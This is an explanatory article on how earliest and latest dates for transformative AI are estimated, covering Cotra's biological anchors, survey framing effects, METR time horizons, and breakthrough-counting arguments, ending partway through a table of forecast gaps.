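# Earliest and latest dates for transformative AI: how bounding estimates are made and how they shape policy and research

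## What a timeline bound is and which way it points

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or influence. Long-range forecasts are usually about transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do most of what people can do. Many forecasters give one central date. Others try only to bound the date, arguing that it would be very surprising if such AI arrived before a certain year, or if it still hadn't arrived by a certain year. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended this more modest aim in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the forecasting model he relied on, but still thought it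 good enough to show how seriously to take the prospect of transformative AI this century.

The labels for these bounds can be confusing. In January 2025, the blogger Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which describes two scenarios for AGI, defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. The slow scenario was the slowest he could make a good argument for, and he told readers to think of it as "a lower bound on AI progress". Because the slowest progress gives the latest arrival, a lower bound on progress gives the latest date for AGI, not the soonest. Newman's slow scenario stops at 2035 without AGI, so it puts the latest date somewhere after 2035 and leaves open how long after. The soonest date comes from his fast scenario, where he had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without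 several extra strokes of luck.

Karnofsky uses the opposite label for the same side. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote of a "soft upper bound" on timelines, meaning a date by which transformative AI should probably have arrived. The labels differ because Newman was bounding a speed and Karnofsky a date. In the Yudkowsky dialogue that Karnofsky was answering, one of the characters claims an upper bound on a third quantity, the computation that human-level AI requires. A larger requirement means a later date, so that bound also belongs on the late side.

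| | Earliest plausible date | Latest plausible date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Arrival before it would be very surprising | It would be very surprising if arrival had not happened by then |
| As a bound on the date | Lower | Upper |
| As a bound on the speed of progress | Upper | Lower |
| As a bound on the computation needed | Lower | Upper |
| Newman's version | End of 2028 | Some time after 2035 |

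With the names in the top row, nobody has to ask which quantity the forecaster had in mind.

### Medians, most likely years and scenarios

Forecasters also publish dates that are not bounds. A median is the date with even odds of arrival before and after it. The most likely year is the year with the highest probability, and it can be far from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives arrival a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the decades after that. In this one forecast, the most likely year is 2027, the median falls in 2030, and the date by which she is 90% sure of arrival could easily be past 2050.

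This is roughly what went wrong in the coverage of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates AI research in 2027. Two of its authors had later medians for AGI at the time: 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. When the group released a new model some months later, reporters at the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model and wrote that the forecast had slipped. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that these were different statistics, and that the default date on its website came from Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's forecast had slipped, but the correct comparison was between his medians, which moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

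In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that on the most important points his team had written down what they thought most likely, though one could debate whether, for timelines, this meant the median or the mode. He also agreed with the interviewer that many of the story's very concrete events were individually unlikely. Every added detail makes a story less probable, so a vivid scenario with a year attached is weak evidence about the range of dates. It can illustrate a bound only if its author deliberately made it as extreme as they could defend, as Newman did with both of his scenarios.

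### How firm a bound is

A hard bound holds with certainty. If a training run must last six months, it cannot finish in four, and the only doubt is whether it must last six months. Yudkowsky raised this kind of doubt about the supposed upper bound on computation, which assumes that the method under discussion can produce human-level intelligence at all. He thought that assumption was probably false. Karnofsky replied that a slightly modified version of it seemed to him "tentative and probably true". A bound that depends on a premise that is only probably true is soft, meaning that it holds with some stated probability, such as 90%. Nearly all bounds on AI timelines are soft.

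How soft a bound is depends on the probability attached to it, which words convey poorly. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a 60–65% chance, but he lowered this one to about 50% because he felt that such a large claim carried a burden of proof. That makes 2060 a median. He would be "significantly surprised" if it had not arrived by 2100, but he put the chance of arrival by then at two in three, leaving a one-in-three chance that it comes later or never. He gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by 2036.

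Karnofsky also gave the range of other people's estimates that he could sympathize with for each date: 10–50% by 2036, 25–75% by 2060, and from a third to about 90% by 2100. A planner who wants a latest date with 90% confidence will not find one here, since about 90% by 2100 is the highest estimate Karnofsky thought reasonable.

Most bounds are also conditional. Newman excluded catastrophes, war among them, and any deliberate pause in AI development. The 2020 report behind Karnofsky's argument assumes that algorithms, spending and computing prices carry on along a "business-as-usual" path. Conditions of this sort do more damage to latest dates than to earliest ones. A war or a pause would delay AI, so it can falsify a claim that AI will have arrived by 2045 but hardly a claim that it will not arrive before 2028. A forecaster can put the condition back in by weighting the two cases:

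P(arrival by T) = P(arrival by T, if no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(arrival by T, if disruption) × P(disruption)

A latest plausible date might hold with 90% probability if nothing disrupts progress. If disruption has a 20% chance, and arrival by the same date would then be only 30% likely, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. A planner who still treats the date as a 90% bound thinks the chance of missing it is 10%, when it is actually 22%. The 90% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to impose a pause, and the 78% figure to someone who has to live with whatever others decide.

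### The event comes before the date

Timeline bounds are not directly comparable if they date different events. The best-known demonstration of this is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

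The survey's median dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, although occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would remain. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years. The gap is smaller at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation. A planner who picks the wrong question will therefore be off by ten years if she uses this survey for an earliest plausible date, and by 69 years if she uses the median.

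Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and that the question about labor came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out the explanation that the later date includes the decades companies would take to adopt the machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give that explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. Respondents may have ignored the instruction, a possibility Grace and colleagues raised in their 2024 preprint, but then the later date reflects a misreading and not a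 forecast of adoption.

Forecasts of the same event can differ depending on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. On the question about tasks, people who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

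Even if Sarma and colleagues misdescribe the survey, they usefully distinguish three stages that a forecast could refer to. Capability existence is when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when widely used products and workflows incorporate that ability. Societal transformation is when it begins to measurably affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

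An AI capability has to exist before anyone can deploy it, and has to be in use before it transforms anything. An earliest plausible date for the capability is therefore also an earliest plausible date for the transformation it causes, though it may be much too early to be informative. A latest plausible date for the capability does not carry over in the same way, so someone who is 90% sure that a system will exist by 2040 has to add the years of deployment before drawing conclusions about society by 2040.

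In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a longer list of things people mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He wrote that, if nobody acts to slow progress, it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" to reach the end of 2028 without something close to a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research. This soft, conditional latest date is the same as the earliest date Newman had given 22 months before. The two estimates are compatible because Newman was estimating when AI would replace people across almost the whole economy.

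### FLOP, effective compute and time horizon

Some forecasters start with a quantity they can measure and then convert it into a date. One such quantity is the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^6 seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP in total. Writers often confuse this total with FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

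As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces more capable models. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as many FLOP, with algorithms that need only a third as many for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

Time horizon measures ability directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains the method. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people carry out well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer for people. In its simplest form the curve is

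P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a human expert and b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

Measured time horizons have grown steeply, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). But the confidence interval on the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI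 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

To turn a time horizon into a date, forecasters must also guess which horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project used horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to such an AI, or whether any finite one did.

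### What a usable bound must include

1. The event. Say what the AI can do or what effect it has had, and whether the date is for the first working system, its wide use or its effect on society.
2. The direction. Write "not before" or "by", followed by a date. "Lower bound" and "conservative" will mislead somebody.
3. The probability. The survey's 10% chance by 2027 of machines that outperform people at every task can serve as an earliest plausible date, for a planner who accepts one chance in ten of being caught out.
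4. The conditions. List what the forecaster assumes will not happen, and how likely she thinks it is that the assumption holds.
5. The date on which the forecaster made it. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author of the new forecast expected one in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

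## The latest date: working out when there would be enough computing power

One way to estimate a latest plausible date is to pick an amount of computation that would surely be enough to train transformative AI, even by crude methods, and work out when somebody could afford it. If a method that needs less computation turns up first, transformative AI arrives earlier and the latest date still holds, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess which method will succeed. The estimate does assume that the crude method would work, and that whoever buys the computation would by then have everything the method needs besides chips.

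The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's draft report of over 200 pages for Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that the funder had billions of dollars to give away and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it. By a transformative model she meant a single AI whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. When she posted the work as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs by themselves.

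### Six guesses at the computation required

Because nobody had trained a transformative model, Cotra started from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into making one. Her smallest estimate counts only the computation a brain performs as one person grows up. On her central estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Partly because AI models need far more experience than children do, she multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 had trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

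Her largest estimate covers all of evolution since the first animals with neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm, which she put at 10^4 operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. By this estimate, one second of evolution took more computation than AlphaStar's entire training run.

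Most of her weight went to estimates in between, which start from the brain's size and not its history. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs may be less efficient than evolved ones. N is the number of trials the model needs in order to learn. It grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), which she expected to be about 3 × 10^14. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that passes before anyone can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a research program.

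H was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three anchors. The short-horizon anchor has a median H of 32 seconds and needs about 10^31 FLOP, spread over about 3 × 10^13 trials. The medium-horizon anchor has a median H of 8.8 hours, and the long-horizon anchor about a year. Another anchor keeps the long trials but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, on the reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than whole brains.

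| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times higher than the calculation above gives, because Cotra cut off the low end of the distribution. If a run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10^23 FLOP, were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore gave no probability to anything smaller and reduced the probability of sizes from there up to 10^27 FLOP.

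The weights are Cotra's judgments. She treated the long horizon as a naive default that errs on the side of caution, and gave an 80% chance that this anchor or one requiring less computation would turn out right, though she could see how somebody might say one in three. For the evolution anchor or one requiring less computation, she said 90%, thought 75% defensible, and could not see a case for 50% or less. Other accounts of the draft sometimes differ from it. For example, the summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives weights of 15%, 30% and 20% for the three horizons and slightly different medians for two of them.

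### When somebody could pay for it

Three trends bring a large training run within reach. In Cotra's best guess, as Epoch AI describes it, spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years or so. While the trends hold steady,

years = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth)

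where yearly growth is the growth in effective compute, with all three trends multiplied together.

Take the genome anchor. Her inputs for 2025 are a largest run costing $1 billion and a price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so 4 × 10^26 FLOP are available. The requirement was 3 × 10^33 in 2020 and halves every three years, which leaves about 9.4 × 10^32 in 2025. Yearly growth is 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/3), or 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.26 = 2.35. Then

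years = log((9.4 × 10^32) / (4 × 10^26)) / log(2.35) = 6.37 / 0.371 ≈ 17

and the run becomes affordable in about 2042.

The date is not very sensitive to the requirement because it depends on the requirement's logarithm. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1 / 0.371, or 2.7 years. In one of Cotra's sketches, a fixed share of the training material goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. With a share of 80% the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with 20% it is 4.4 years. The second case needs about 150,000 times as much computation as the first, but at this rate of growth that much becomes available only 14 years later.

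That holds only while all three trends continue, and Cotra put a ceiling on each. Spending on one run could not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Chip prices leveled off after improving about a millionfold. Algorithms could cut the requirement by a factor of only 100 for the lifetime anchor and 1,000 for the genome anchor. In the worked example, the 2042 run costs about $390 billion, which is close to 1% of American GDP if the economy grows by 3% a year. A more demanding anchor would run into the ceiling, and from then on every further factor of ten takes longer:

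| What is still growing | Yearly growth | Years for each factor of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, chips and algorithms at full pace | 2.35 | 2.7 |
| Chips and algorithms; spending only as fast as GDP | 1.71 | 4.3 |
| Chips; spending only as fast as GDP | 1.36 | 7.5 |
| Spending only as fast as GDP | 1.03 | 78 |

A latest date can therefore depend more on the ceilings than on the anchors. If two forecasters' estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of 1,000, their dates will be eight years apart if all the trends continue, and more than two centuries apart if chips and algorithms have both stalled.

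The Apollo program, which took about 0.8% of American GDP at its peak, is a precedent for the ceiling on spending. Epoch AI calculated that spending the same share today, $244 billion a year, for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Without accounting for improvements in algorithms since 2020, that is more than the lifetime anchor requires and about an eightieth of what the short-horizon anchor requires.

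### Three results, and no date at 90%

Cotra ran the calculation with three sets of assumptions. Her best guess gave an 18% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2036, with a median of about 2050. The conservative assumptions gave a 2% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2090, while the aggressive ones gave 45% and about 2040. The conservative median is the closest of these to a late scenario, but it still leaves a 50% chance that the computation would be unaffordable in about 2090.

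The best guess doesn't give a firm latest date either. Epoch AI lists its probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, which puts the 90% point somewhere in the next century. Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that no anchor is high enough, and in that case she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century, so no trend in prices or spending could push her probability for 2100 above 90%.

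These are also probabilities that somebody could afford the computation, not that transformative AI will exist. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra as expecting the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI for a year as close as 2025, since developers would still lack data, testing and regulatory approval even if they could pay for the chips. She expected it to underestimate the chance for 2075, because someone would probably have found an entirely different path by then. If she was right, her late dates are too late, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

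### Karnofsky's case for bounding

Karnofsky accepted that anyone was unlikely to build transformative AI through one enormous run of blind trial and error on the hardest tasks, as the calculation assumes. He expected narrow systems to earn money, attract talent and gather data, and gradually to merge into something broader. He also accepted that the calculation leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. Climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, he wrote, and this calculation doesn't do the equivalent for AI. An enthusiastic reader of the *Draft report on AI timelines* made the opposite comparison, saying that Cotra's framework does for AI forecasting what climate models do for climate forecasting. Karnofsky's comparison is more accurate, because a climate model that left out a major influence such as the oceans would be little use for predicting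 a specific temperature.

He used the calculation to check his sense of how surprising it would be if people had still failed to build transformative AI by a given date. For each date, he considered how much computation they would be able to afford and how much time they would have had to solve everything else.

On Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers could afford some of the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain and tasks that are very expensive to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data, about as long as passed between the Apple IIe and Karnofsky's essay. Karnofsky based his "mild surprise" and his 50% estimate on this. By 2100, developers could afford to repeat the computation of all animals in history, and they would have had more time than programmable computers have existed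 so far. He therefore raised his estimate to two in three for 2100.

The estimate for 2036 is different because failure by then would not surprise him at all. He gave at least 10% because the report contains concrete scenarios in which enough computation is affordable in time, and because profits from AI might pay for faster progress. He went no higher than 50% because every such scenario needed several uncertain things to go right. For example, the computation would be very hard to afford by 2036 if long-horizon tasks turn out to be essential.

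The weak point is the burden of proof, which alone brought his figure for 2060 down to 50%. Cotra made a similar correction. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her argument that her estimates should in principle be too late, since somebody may find a method that needs less computing power, and her decision to treat them as a "rough central estimate" anyway. So the sufficiency argument alone gives earlier dates than either of them published. Their figures already include some caution, so anyone who uses them as a latest date shouldn't add more for the same reason.

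### Whether computation bounds anything

In the 2021 dialogue that Karnofsky was answering, Yudkowsky objected that a forecaster can get the biology right and still know nothing about the date. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain. Yudkowsky thought that Moravec never really knew that people could get human-level AI from that much computation, and that Cotra didn't either. He expected her figures for parameters and training examples to be wildly inapplicable to whatever method first produces AGI.

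This complaint is a serious one against an estimate of the year AGI will arrive, but much less serious against an upper bound. Cotra had written that by the time the expensive route is affordable, it is plausible that somebody will have used that route "or any cheaper route". If AGI comes in 2035 from a method nobody has thought of yet, a latest date of 2060 is still correct, even though her parameters are irrelevant to that method.

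The bound would fail if the compute-heavy method did not work, as Yudkowsky thought probable. He suspected that GPT-3's exact architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with existing techniques, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky did not believe the exact architecture would work either. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he defended something "not too far off", with decades of new ideas and training environments added. The disagreement is therefore about how much an engineer may modify the crude method before Cotra's calculation of the computing power it needs no longer applies. Events have favored Karnofsky so far, and according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the improvement since 2020 has come from computation.

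Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away. He cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule badly and that his own median was 40 years away. He added that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020 would look impressive if transformative AI arrived around 2060, and even more so if it arrived sooner. Karnofsky took the dialogue to imply that Yudkowsky's own median was between 2025 and 2040. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's calculation gave nobody a reason to believe in any date, and if Karnofsky read him correctly, he was not arguing for a later date than hers.

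A more ordinary objection is that computation may be necessary but not sufficient. Karnofsky pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. This could be hard under the long-horizon anchor, where each trial lasts about a year of subjective time. Cotra expected that the model would have to run far faster than real time to finish training, and that people could then supply only a tiny part of its experience. Somebody would have to build a world for it to practice in, and buying chips would not help if nobody knew how to build one that teaches the right skills.

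Karnofsky answered that when money and computation are plentiful and one obstacle remains, a great many people will work on it. This is fairly convincing for 2100 and much less so for 2036, and he said himself that 15 years might be too short to assemble the data and environments. The reader who liked the climate comparison gave a more technical answer, which was that someone who thinks data is the constraint can raise the required computation and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The formula will still produce a date, but its accuracy will depend on the trend in data, which is harder to measure than the price of chips.

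### Whether evolution is really the ceiling

In the sufficiency argument, the evolution anchor is supposed to be the amount of computing power that would surely be enough. Karnofsky called it very conservative, since machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. Cotra spent less time on it than on any other anchor.

Critics say the estimate is too low because Cotra counted the operations in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. An engineer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate enough weather, food, predators and other animals for the same abilities to be useful. For most kinds of training, simulating the environment takes little computation, and Cotra expected that running an environment would usually take much less than running the AI inside it. But simulating an ocean with 10^21 worms could easily take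 more computation than simulating the worms' nervous systems.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed the criticisms and the alternative figures, which ranged from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP up to 10^60. One way to limit the guesswork is to convert the energy available to living things into computation. Assuming the lowest energy that physics allows for each operation gives a very high ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the rates that brains and bodies actually achieve, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's number. This is good evidence that she did not badly undercount the animals' computation. It doesn't answer the objection about the environment, because an engineer may also have to simulate things that use no food energy, such as falling rocks.

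Cotra's own inputs also leave a large gap between the computation people could buy in 2100 and what the evolution anchor requires. If the American economy grows at 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it will be about $2.2 trillion in 2100. At her maximum of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that buys about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, and the anchor requires nearly 50,000 times more. Karnofsky's statement that by 2100 people could afford to match all the animals in history is therefore true only of effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. Relying on those gains is awkward because the anchor is meant to cover the case in which human designs save very little computation compared with natural selection.

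The evolution anchor carries 10% of the weight, so even if it were completely out of reach this century, the probability for 2100 would fall from 78% to no less than 68%. The median would barely move. But a planner looking for a latest date at 80% or 90% confidence relies on the part of the distribution that this anchor affects most.

### An upper bound without biology

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a forecaster then at Epoch AI, proposed a way to bound the computation without comparisons to brains or evolution. He asked how much training a language model would need before a text it wrote, if long enough to matter, was indistinguishable from a person's.

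A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scaling laws describe how its errors shrink as developers use more computation. Some error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The remainder, R, measures how far the model's writing differs statistically from human writing. An ideal judge who reads text from the model gains on average R units of evidence per token that no human wrote it. The number of tokens the judge needs is then roughly

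tokens = ln(odds) / R

where the odds express how sure the judge wants to be. If R is 0.001 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the answer is 4.6 / 0.001, or 4,600 tokens, which is a medium-length article. A model that can write a whole scientific paper without giving itself away, Barnett reasoned, could do much of the intellectual work that goes into one.

He presented the result as an upper bound for several reasons. Human readers are much worse than an ideal judge, an AI can do a job as well as a person without matching the person's style, and someone may find a training method that needs less computation. However, the requirement rises steeply with length. Going from 4,600 tokens to 46,000 requires R to fall tenfold. If R is inversely proportional to the 0.15 power of computation, which is roughly what published scaling laws have implied, that takes almost five million times as much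 computation. At the full pace of Cotra's trends, this increase adds 18 years.

Barnett's method replaces the horizon length, Cotra's most uncertain input, with a length of text, which is easy to picture. It adds the assumption that imitating the finished product is enough. A model could pass the judge's test by inventing data for an experiment that nobody ran, and the resulting paper would be of little use. To get a date, Epoch AI combined the computing requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, the same three trends that Cotra used. Comparing the two methods can therefore help check how much computation is enough, but any errors in projecting when someone could afford it would affect both.

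## The earliest date: counting what must happen first

An argument for an earliest date starts from the steps that transformative AI can't do without, whereas an argument for a latest date starts from something that would be enough to produce it. The forecaster estimates the least time each necessary step could take, then adds up the times of steps that must happen in sequence and counts only the slowest of those that can happen in parallel. Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build, and the model that will train there depends on two inventions, one building on the other, that take at least nine months each. Training can start after 24 months at the earliest, because the inventions could be done in 18. If training takes another four months, the model can't exist for at least 28 months.

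Forgetting a step makes the date too early, but the claim that something will not happen before then still holds. Including a step that somebody could have skipped, or using a step's typical time instead of its minimum, can make the date too late and the claim false. A forecaster who wants a safe earliest date should therefore leave doubtful steps off the list, even though the result looks less thorough.

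The same reasoning can test someone else's date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out what would have to happen along the way for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI to be likely, and gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Newman's count of breakthroughs

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman built his fast scenario by removing obstacles. Developers are running short of good training text, so in this scenario AI generates the data. Progress comes from many separate experiments that can run wherever there is electricity, so nobody has to build one gigantic data center. AI tools design and run most of those experiments.

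He could not remove the need for new ideas. He thought AI would probably need a way to keep its own notes and plans and to go on learning from experience before it could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. It would also have to handle messy problems that are inseparable from their surroundings. He had no clear idea how developers could achieve this last ability quickly, but the scenario depended on it.

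He then estimated how long such ideas take. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and he dated o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, to January 2025. In those 22 months he counted one major breakthrough, training models by trial and error on machine-generated chains of reasoning. Since AGI needed several more, it should take at least twice as long, or 44 months. That would be September 2028, and Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of that year. Bigger budgets and help from AI might speed up progress, but developers were also using up the easy gains and working on increasingly complicated systems.

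He would expect AGI sooner only if more or less all of three further things happened:

- Researchers get lucky, with several unexpected advances within about two years, each at least as important as the one behind reasoning models. Even that might not be enough unless the advances deal with the specific weaknesses above.
- Small improvements in training cross some threshold and produce large gains in long-range planning, resistance to trickery and other key abilities.
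- Algorithms keep getting more efficient extremely fast, so that companies can deploy advanced AI on a massive scale although chip production can't grow that quickly.

The weak point is the pace, which Newman took from a single breakthrough. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, on average one every 22 months. The chance of at least k of them within t months is then

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where m = t/22

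| Breakthroughs needed after January 2025 | Chance of having them by the end of 2028 | Date by which the chance reaches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% | December 2025 |
| 3 | 37% | January 2027 |
| 4 | 18% | March 2028 |

If two or three breakthroughs are enough, the end of 2028 is much too late to be the earliest plausible date. The date is more reasonable if four are needed, which may be closer to what Newman had in mind, since he wrote elsewhere in the essay that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year. The table also leaves out the time needed to turn ideas into products and build enough chips to run them, so the real chances are lower than it shows. But multiplying the number of breakthroughs by the average time between them gives something closer to a middle estimate than a minimum.

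The count is also uncertain. Newman acknowledged that some "breakthroughs" might be ordinary progress passing a threshold nobody had noticed. One reader replied that scaling up existing methods could well produce AI able to do most of a research engineer's job, and that the remaining ideas might then follow quickly.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used a more detailed list for the forecast behind *AI 2027*. They estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, a narrower milestone than AGI. Such a system can do any coding that AI research involves. The company that owns it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

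Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. They considered the benchmark saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 2 to past record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

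A model that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, because the benchmark's tasks last hours, involve little existing code, and come with a scoring function that the AI can consult at any time. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and defined a milestone for each, worded as "same as above, but" with one more difficulty. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI must reach them in order, and the times can be added together. The table gives the median number of months for each gap at the 2024 pace of progress, with the low end of the 80% interval in brackets. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed their own estimates.

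| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 (2) | 16 (1) | 12.7 (1.7) |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5) | 3 (0.5) | 11 (2.4) |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8) | 3 (0.5) | 18.3 (1.7) |
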